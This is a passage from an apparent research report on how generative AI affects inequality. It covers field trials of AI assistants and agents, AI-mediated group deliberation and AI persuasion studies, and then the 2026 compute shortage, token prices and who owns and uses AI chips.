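The gap between strong and weak workers therefore narrowed in both relative and absolute terms. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. The best workers resolved a slightly smaller share of problems than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

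The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the main comparison is between workers who already had it and those who didn't yet. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, but a pilot that randomly chose about 25 workers gave similar results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so they can't show whether the beginners earned more. If beginners with the assistant can replace experienced staff, the employer may even gain the most bargaining power.

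### Small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023 they randomly gave 322 of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs free, unlimited access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The other 318 received a written business guide. The participants ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafes, and half were 26 or younger.

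The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had previously performed above the median did about 15 per cent better than similar owners without the adviser, while those below the median did about 8 per cent worse. Together, these effects would raise the ratio of the stronger group's performance to the weaker group's by a quarter.

There is better evidence that the AI hurt weaker business owners than that it helped stronger ones. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker owners did nearly 10 per cent worse, while the stronger ones "may have benefited". After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

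Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices or advertise. When describing recent changes to their business, 39 per cent of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often found ideas that suited their business. One internet cafe owner, for example, began renting out gaming accessories.

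A price cut can easily reduce profit. A shopkeeper who buys soap for 80 shillings a bar and sells it for 100 makes 20 shillings on each bar. Cutting the price by 10 per cent halves that margin, so the shopkeeper has to sell twice as many bars to earn the same profit.

This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, so it is less certain than the difference in results. In an early draft, Otis and colleagues suggested instead that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems.

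### Narrow tasks and open-ended choices

The support workers were also free to ignore the AI, and on average they followed 38 per cent of its suggestions. Productivity rose by about 25 per cent among those who followed the most suggestions and by 10 per cent among those who followed the fewest. The assistant dealt with a limited range of questions, had learned from conversations with known outcomes, and made no suggestion when it had too little data. A worker with poor judgement could usually do better just by following its suggestions more often.

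The Kenyan AI adviser gave each owner about 24 suggestions on average, and its only information about the business was what the owner typed. Some suggestions could raise profits and others could lower them, so owners needed good judgement to benefit.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) also finds in other studies that AI narrows differences when it reliably supplies expertise that weaker users lack, and can widen them when users have to decide which answers to trust. In a trial with 758 management consultants, for example, the weaker half improved by 43 per cent and the stronger half by 17 per cent on tasks the model could do well. On a task beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

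AI advice for tenants could have either effect. A tool that looks up the deadline for an appeal resembles the support assistant, while one that suggests ways to deal with a difficult landlord resembles the Kenyan adviser. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers explain the Kenyan trial to managers and recommend giving the AI more information about the user's situation so that it can filter out unsuitable advice.

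### Newer models and AI agents

The Kenyan trial used a model from 2023. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model, GPT-4.1, in an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina at the end of 2025. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out the cause of a business problem, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant.

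Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less. With AI, the gap fell to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. The task required judgement, but the documents contained everything participants needed, whereas the Kenyan owners had to predict how real customers would react.

Even when the AI can do the task, some people get more out of it than others. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants studied a technical subject on their own with either AI or traditional materials. How much AI helped them depended on how well they could get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them. People who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Grades and previous knowledge didn't predict the benefit. Giving participants maps of the main concepts reduced the spread in results, so simple guidance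 may help weaker users catch up.

All of these tools left the final work to the user. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that handled customer chats itself. Their 2024 experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao involved 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Workers with the agent supervised it on standard questions, stepping in when necessary, and handled other chats themselves. The agent made chats shorter but substantially lowered customers' ratings of the chats it was allowed to handle. Workers could usually rescue a chat when the agent met a technical problem it couldn't solve, but they were less successful when the customer was already angry.

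In another Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), giving workers an AI assistant shortened chats and raised ratings. These workers still handled the conversations themselves, whereas the agent's supervisor had to notice problems in time.

Sharp and colleagues question whether the benefits for weaker workers will survive a shift from assistants to agents. An assistant can teach beginners as they work. When the assistant at the software company was down, workers who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, though the estimates are noisy. A worker who only supervises an agent gets less practice. Agents may also fail to even out differences between their users. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' results in the experiment by Imas and colleagues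 varied more than those of people who negotiated directly.

### When only some people have the tool

Trials that give people equal access to an AI tool cannot show what happens when access is rationed. Researchers usually assign the tool at random, but when computing power is scarce, it may go to people who can pay or whom an employer or supplier prefers. These people may differ from everyone else in skill and in how they use the tool.

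The Argentine trial shows how much this could matter, because it tested both education groups with and without AI. Combining its results gives an average score for each of the four cases, measured in standard deviations above the score of less educated people without AI.

| Who has AI | Less educated people | More educated people | Lead of the more educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
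| Everyone | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Only more educated people | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Only less educated people | 1.24 | 0.55 | −0.69 |

If the assistant were available only to more educated people, their lead would be ten times as large as under equal access, and two and a half times as large as with no AI. The same tool can therefore narrow or widen the difference, depending on who gets it. These figures are for a single task, and hold only if people without AI don't find help elsewhere.

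The software company in the first trial rationed its assistant. Generative AI was expensive at the time, so the company stopped adding workers when it reached the limit in its contract, and a new worker could get a place only when someone else left. Before they had the assistant, the workers who eventually got it resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Places went to a group that was stronger on average, even though weaker workers had more to gain. Managers may not have chosen the stronger workers deliberately.

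In Kenya, by contrast, more compute would probably have made little difference, because it would not have helped the owners choose between good and bad ideas. They already had unlimited access, and the typical owner sent only about nine messages, so a moderate usage limit would have affected few of them.

### AI mediation of group decisions

Even skilled people can be at a disadvantage in a group decision when others outnumber or outrank them. An AI mediator could help by making sure that the group's proposal also reflects their views. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. A mediator of this kind could make it easier for a thousand tenants to agree on a demand.

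Each member of a group writes an opinion. One AI model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

The researchers tested the system with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated its statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56 per cent preferred the system's statements. The groups were less divided afterwards.

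To see whether minorities kept their influence, the researchers split each group by whether members had initially agreed or disagreed with a position, and estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted each side in proportion to its size. The statements revised after the criticism gave the minority more than its proportional weight.

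But a minority can have influence on average and still have none in some groups. If one person in each group of five disagrees, that person's view could have a weight of 40 per cent in half the groups and zero in the others, which averages 20 per cent. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) therefore argues for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every deliberation.

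People who influence the wording may still have no influence over the decision. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which some group members were senior to others. In one version, the AI posted its own arguments against the majority view. In another, members with minority views sent them privately to the AI, which paraphrased them for the group. Whatever the AI did, the final decision matched the senior members' preferences in 80 per cent of cases.

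The AI's own counterarguments made minority members feel less isolated and more satisfied. Having the AI paraphrase their views encouraged them to take part more, but left them less satisfied and less comfortable speaking openly. The majority tended to dismiss messages from the AI, so minority members felt ignored even when it had passed on their views.

A mediator also can't represent people who refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Others may not have time to read the statements, write comments and come back for later rounds. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but people's influence would depend on how well their representatives understood and argued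 for their views.

### Persuading other people

Someone who uses AI to persuade others may need hardly any skill of their own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

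| Persuader | Number of people | Preparation | Change in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
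| AI | – | – | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but AI still beat those who were coached by about 4 points. No individual persuader's estimated effect was clearly above the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

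The AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate.

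An elite debater was almost twice as persuasive as a randomly recruited person, but either could persuade people more effectively by handing the conversation to AI. Access to the AI and to an audience could therefore matter more than talent.

A conversation of this length might use 10,000 tokens, including reprocessing earlier messages, which would cost five cents at $5 per million tokens. A million conversations would cost $50,000, while paying people the debaters' basic wage of £30 an hour to hold them would cost about £7 million. Even if the price of compute rose tenfold, the AI would still be much cheaper.

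Finding a million people willing to chat for 14 minutes is harder. The participants earned about £12 an hour, so paying a million people at that rate would cost £2.8 million. Political parties and large companies already have contact lists, and online platforms have their own audiences. A small charity could afford the AI but might struggle to reach as many people.

The effects also fade, which favours organisations that can reach people repeatedly. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

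If both sides in a campaign use AI, much of the advantage it gives them may cancel out. The experiments compared AI only with people, so they didn't measure how much a better model would gain against a worse one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers could gain power even if both sides had equal access, because suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. A tenants' group campaigning for rent control could have the same subscription as the landlords' association and still lose if the supplier prevented its model from arguing for rent control.

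## Measurements of how scarce compute is and what the tools cost

Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chips became scarce in 2026 and their rents rose, but tokens got cheaper. The cost of using an AI tool is proportional to the price of tokens, so a shortage of compute doesn't affect all users in the same way, and many may hardly notice it.

### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

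Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips ran one model, Kimi K2.6. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index.

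The chips first process all of the prompt's tokens at once and store some intermediate results. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so the limit is how fast the chips can calculate. They then write the answer one token at a time. For each token, they have to fetch the model's weights (about 500 gigabytes) and the stored results from memory. They do little arithmetic with this data, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves from memory to the processor.

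Suppliers spread this cost by batching, which means fetching the weights once and using them to write the next token for many users. Suppose B users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get an answer of 1,000. In theory, a rack of 72 GB200 chips needs

time for arithmetic = 1.5 × B milliseconds

time for moving data = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack can fetch data and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the job takes. Fetching the weights 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds, however many users share them. With 100 users, the whole job takes 919 milliseconds, or about 9 per user. With 869 users, it takes 1,304 milliseconds, or 1.5 per user. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users slows everyone down without producing more tokens per second in total.

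Suppliers can also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead and the large model to check them all at once, which multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. With this included, the theoretical estimate is about 640,000 tokens a second per rack. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 400,000 after comparing the theory with 111 test runs on real hardware.

| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | World output, tokens written per second |
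|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Output falls fortyfold from the shortest requests to the longest, mostly because the chips have to process much more input. The total of input and output tokens falls only from 180 billion a second to about 65 billion. Long prompts also require more arithmetic per token, and fewer users can usefully share a rack. The best batch size drops from 869 users to 130 at 25,000 tokens.

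A shortage affects an agent that has to track months of letters and offers much more than it affects a tenant who asks a chatbot about one clause, because the agent sends longer requests. The estimate may overstate this difference because it treats every request as new, while suppliers often store text that an agent has already read and charge less for using it again.

### Supply and demand

Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of this size to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing much faster. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold in a year, and the estimated total for all suppliers, about 5 billion tokens a second, has grown at a similar rate. The chips could handle that total if most requests were short or of medium length.

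To see how high demand might go, Epoch AI also calculated what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at two large technology companies may. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. If S is supply, D is demand and both keep growing at these rates, demand overtakes supply after

t = ln(S / D) / ln(10 / 3.4) years

| Starting demand | Short requests | Medium requests | Longest requests |
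|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens a second | 4.3 years | 3.2 years | 10 months |
| 4 billion tokens a second | 18 months | 5 months | Already eight times supply |

Epoch AI's estimates range from "already" to "after 2029", depending mainly on how long requests are and how many people adopt agents. It calls these estimates highly uncertain but concludes that a crunch is probably near, particularly for agents.

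Token counts are an uncertain measure of demand for compute, partly because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens. If the average token takes half as much compute as it did a year earlier because it comes from a smaller model, a tenfold rise in tokens over that year raises demand for compute only fivefold. But more efficient models also create new demand by making more uses worthwhile.

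The estimate also leaves out the other 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power and assumes that the Blackwell chips only serve users. These two simplifications may roughly cancel out. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim cites reports that AI companies use about 60 per cent of their compute for research and development. If that holds across the industry, about 40 per cent is left for users, which is roughly the Blackwell chips' share of the total.

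Epoch AI predicts that a compute crunch would raise the price of the most capable models and move everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones. These users would not necessarily get worse results than before, because small models are improving fast enough to match today's most capable models soon. But they would be at a disadvantage relative to people who pay for better models.

### The shortage of 2026

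Companies trying to rent chips already faced a shortage by the time of this estimate. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the market in early 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute each month. It found that the price of renting an H100, a chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected the price to fall as the better Blackwell chips arrived.

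Prices understate how hard it was to get compute. On-demand providers, which rent out chips by the hour, seldom change their posted prices, so in a shortage customers find nothing available at those prices. By March, on-demand chips of every type had sold out. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 Hopper chips, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

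Large companies with good credit had an advantage in getting chips. The large AI laboratories signed four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips. Cloud companies like such contracts because banks will lend against them. The laboratories also renewed their leases on older chips, so few of those came back onto the market. Smaller AI companies, which usually rent for one to three years, had to compete for the remaining chips and often had to pay more in advance. A start-up with enough money for the chips it needed could still be unable to find any.

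Supply was slow to respond because each part of the chain depends on another. Heim points out that the chipmaker TSMC can't afford to build a factory without customers to fill it, and that makers of memory and gas turbines can't expand quickly either. SemiAnalysis adds that memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators postponed or abandoned new data centres. This happened even though, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026.

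Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that Nvidia indicated in late August that production could fall about $100 billion short of what customers would need in 2027. Nvidia has an interest in saying that customers want more than it can make, and SemiAnalysis isn't disinterested either, since it arranges some rentals. But rents kept rising through the early autumn, which supports both companies' accounts.

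### Conflicting reports about rents in November

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to a summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news report. One cause was a new American export rule, which put chips that had served Chinese customers back on the rental market. More expensive credit and delays in building data centres had also reduced demand.

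SpaceX, which both uses and rents out chips, cut its prices for small groups of Blackwell chips. Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on these cuts, *AI*, adds that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate. Brokers also told The Information that some start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to rent out the extras (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

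Other reports from the same weeks show rents holding steady or rising. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports rent increases for three types of chip at providers other than the largest cloud companies. 证券时报's *英伟达算力芯片长期合约面临价格回落 虚实几何？*, another Chinese report, found that hourly rents had fallen far less than multi-year contract prices. In a Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), the head of markets at Ornn, a trading platform that publishes rental prices, calls the fall a one-time dip. The latest SemiAnalysis figures come from 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), published on 6 December.

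| Chips | Type of rental | Period | Change in rent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the most advanced | Multi-year contracts | A few weeks in autumn | −30 to −40% | 财联社 |
| Blackwell, small groups | SpaceX's asking price | November | −20 to −35% | Parekh |
| B200 and B300 | One company's three- to five-year contracts | Since October | −20% | 财联社 |
| B300 and GB300 | Contracts | November | −10% | 华尔街见闻 |
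| B300 | By the hour | Month to 1 December | −11% | 证券时报 |
| B200 | By the hour | Month to 1 December | −2% | 证券时报 |
| H200 | By the hour | Month to 1 December | +8% | 证券时报 |
| B200 | Providers other than the largest clouds | October to November | +11% | EconoTimes |
| B200 | By the hour | Three months to early December | +40% | Сизов |

Much of the conflict disappears once we compare the dates. Parekh reports that the H200's hourly rent on Ornn fell 16 per cent from its peak in early November, whereas the table shows a rise over the month. Both can be true, since working backwards we estimate that the rent was about $6.20 at the start of the month, peaked at almost $7.80, dropped to about $6.50 and recovered to $6.70. A monthly average can also be higher in November than in October even if rents fell late in the month.

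Prices also depend on the length of the contract. A three-year contract mostly covers compute in 2027 and later, when there should be much more of it. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Long contracts can therefore get cheaper while chips available immediately stay expensive.

Rents also depend on how many chips a customer needs together. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that rents are falling mainly for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips without very fast connections, and still rising steeply for the large, fast clusters that developers use to train frontier models. Musk has a financial interest in this claim because he has chips to rent out, but it is consistent with SpaceX's own price cut, which lowered the rent for small customers from about $15 to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google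 already paid. Before the cut, small customers paid about 25 to 50 per cent more per chip than the largest customers.

Nobody knows exactly how much capacity the export rule has released. SemiAnalysis estimates about 300 megawatts, while the head of one small cloud company estimates a gigawatt but still doesn't expect an extraordinary glut. H100 rents rose by almost 60 per cent in a year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which suggests that demand for older chips hasn't collapsed either, though some analysts attribute the rise to tight credit. A company that can't borrow to buy new chips may have to rent old ones.

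### Why tokens got cheaper

How much a chip's rent adds to the price of a token depends on how many tokens the chip can produce. According to SemiAnalysis, Blackwell chips running frontier models generate up to 30 times as many tokens a second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, rented for $2.35 an hour in March, and SemiAnalysis' latest figure for a B200, a Blackwell chip, is $6.62. Paying 2.8 times the rent for 30 times the tokens cuts the hardware cost of each token by about 90 per cent. This is the best case, and a supplier still using old chips benefits much less.

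Competition also pushed prices down. Phillips describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic and pressure from cheap open models, and argues that the AI industry charges less than its costs. If so, investors are subsidising users, and prices could rise when the subsidy ends. SemiAnalysis reports widening margins at several companies that specialise in running models for others. Both may be right, since these companies don't pay to train frontier models.

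Epoch AI's prediction has been half right so far. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48 per cent between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent, so access to frontier models became cheaper per token, contrary to the prediction. Users did move towards small models, as predicted, and EconoTimes names Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash among those whose use grew in November.

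### The price of a token, an ability and a finished task

This shift makes the average price of a token misleading. In November, customers bought 79 per cent more tokens than in October but spent only 8 per cent more, because the average price was 39 per cent lower. The average could fall that much without any supplier cutting its price. For example, if customers bought 100 million tokens in October at an average of $10 per million, they could have bought the same tokens at the same prices in November, plus 79 million from a model that costs slightly more than $1 per million. Some suppliers did cut prices, but the average doesn't show by how much.

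For a user with a fixed need, such as checking a lease, the price of a given level of ability matters more. That price falls faster than list prices, because new models are often better as well as cheaper. GPT-4o, for example, was better than GPT-4 and cost between a sixth and a quarter as much at launch. Gundlach and colleagues treated a ninefold yearly fall in the cost of inference as a low estimate.

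The best models cost much more than merely good ones. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 8 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index, cost about $30. Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about the same as Kimi K2.6.

But users want finished tasks, and an agent has to read a lot before it can write. Epoch AI estimates that if an agent reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Including the reading, a million output tokens cost $60 with Claude and $12 with Kimi. Kimi's output alone costs $4 per million tokens, so reading accounts for two thirds of the $12.

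A task for which an agent writes 100,000 tokens would then cost $6 with Opus and $1.20 with Kimi. If Kimi needs five times as many tokens to finish, the two cost the same. If Kimi needs the same number of tokens but sometimes fails, and the user can recognise a failure and try again, Kimi is cheaper on average as long as it succeeds more than a fifth as often as Opus.

The $4.80 difference hardly matters to anyone in a $10,000 dispute. It starts to matter when one side runs the task thousands of times, because far fewer people can pay for the best answer every time than can pay for one good answer. A landlords' association that has an agent prepare 10,000 cases would pay $60,000 for the better model and $12,000 for the cheaper one.

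### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its index, slightly wider than in October 2025. Individual delays can be longer than the average. In May, Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model on the index, scored close to what GPT-5 had scored nine months earlier.

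Four months is short compared with most lawsuits. A tenant whose case comes to court in a year will probably be able to use an open-weight model as good as the landlord's best model today, though the landlord will have a better one by then. A tenant in talks that end next week has to use what is available now.

Open weights also leave users dependent on suppliers, who can save money by batching many users' requests on the same chips. Just holding Kimi K2.6 in memory takes at least three Blackwell chips. At Ornn's rate of $8.92 an hour for a B200, three chips cost about $27 an hour, however many questions the user asks. For the same money, Moonshot sells almost 7 million output tokens. Running the model privately therefore makes sense for a company with steady work, or for someone who badly needs secrecy or fears losing access. For other people, open weights help mainly by letting many suppliers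 compete to run the same model.

### Who is still short of compute

Frontier developers are still short of compute in December 2026, or at least of large, fast clusters. Musk has publicly offered to rent GB300 chips that are already switched on to run SpaceX's Grok models, so that the company can use its own data centre entirely for training. SpaceX is looking for this compute while cutting the rents it charges for small groups of chips, which shows that one kind of compute is a poor substitute for another.

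The position of small AI companies has improved. For most of the year, rentals of under three years were almost unavailable because laboratories and large cloud companies took nearly all new capacity on five-year contracts. SemiAnalysis reports that buyers can now order as many as 20,000 GB300 chips for delivery from February 2027 and negotiate the price. Until then, they still have to find chips in a tight market.

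Most people who use AI for advice don't rent chips, so they notice scarcity mainly through usage limits. Heim says suppliers have preferred these limits to higher prices. Limits are most common on flat monthly plans, where extra use brings the supplier no extra revenue. Users who pay by the token avoid most of them, so a person with a $20 subscription may reach the limit in the middle of a long task while a company paying by the token can continue.

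Being unable to afford the most capable models is also less of a disadvantage than it was. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work. If even they often choose the cheaper model, a poorer rival loses little by using it for the same work. The poorer rival is still at a disadvantage in long agent tasks, where the model's reading is expensive, and in contests where a slightly better model changes who wins.

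## Measurements of who holds compute and who uses the tools

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They rent much of it to other companies, including the developers of leading models, and use some for purposes such as choosing which advertisements people see. A company's share of compute can therefore be very different from its share of the decision tools that run on it.

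### Owners and countries

Epoch AI measures chips in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners. Smuggled chips would add little, since one estimate for 2024 is just over 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the world's total.

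Like model development, ownership of compute looks much more concentrated by country than by company. The concentration index that Akimitsu uses adds the squares of all owners' percentage shares, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If Google has 25 per cent and the other four companies split their 46 per cent equally, the five contribute about 1,150 points, and smaller owners add little. But all five are American, so when ownership is measured by country, their combined 71 per cent contributes more than 5,000.

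American companies also build data centres abroad, so the owner's nationality doesn't show where the chips are. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that about 70 per cent of new AI data-centre capacity is in the United States and less than 10 per cent in China. In 2022 the United States had 45 to 50 per cent and China 30 to 35 per cent. The US share has grown mainly at the expense of China's, while all other countries together still get about a fifth to a quarter of new capacity.

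A country that relies on American-owned data centres can regulate them but doesn't fully control them, because the American government may also be able to give their owners orders.

China's share is much larger if we count models instead of chips. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

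| What is counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | At least 71% |
| New AI data-centre capacity by location, 2026 | Under 10% | About 70% |
| Downloads of new open-weight models by developer's country, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | 16% |

Most of the other downloads were of models from individuals or international online groups. These figures are only a rough guide to influence over decision tools, because a hobbyist's download counts as much as one by a company that then uses the model to serve a million customers, and because many popular models generate images.

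Still, a small share of the world's compute has been enough to make competitive models. Patel estimates that most leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts of compute, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. A small share may not be enough to serve customers on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, though their lower prices may explain part of the difference.

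Forecasts of China's share of AI compute differ. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Patel expects rapid growth from 2028, when new Chinese factories for processors and memory should be producing millions of chips a year.

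### Owning, renting and using compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents, how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
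| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Google owns almost three times as much compute as OpenAI uses, yet Google's own laboratory may use less than OpenAI does. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents out chips and runs Google's Gemini models for companies. Google uses some of the rest to rank search results, videos and advertisements.

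Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 and the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and they used about half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image generators, robots and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

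These figures leave out the compute that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which might add about a quarter to each developer's total. Suppose a tenant uses a legal assistant built on an OpenAI model that runs in Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI receives part of the revenue, but Microsoft controls the chips and can cut off the assistant's maker. The maker has the account and can cut off the tenant.

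A developer may rent from a competitor. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Korinek and Vipra worried about OpenAI's similar position when Microsoft was its only cloud provider, but Anthropic has several other suppliers.

### Whether two developers could take most of the compute

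Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could take a much larger share within a few years, because their compute has been growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If both rates continue,

share after t years = starting share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^t

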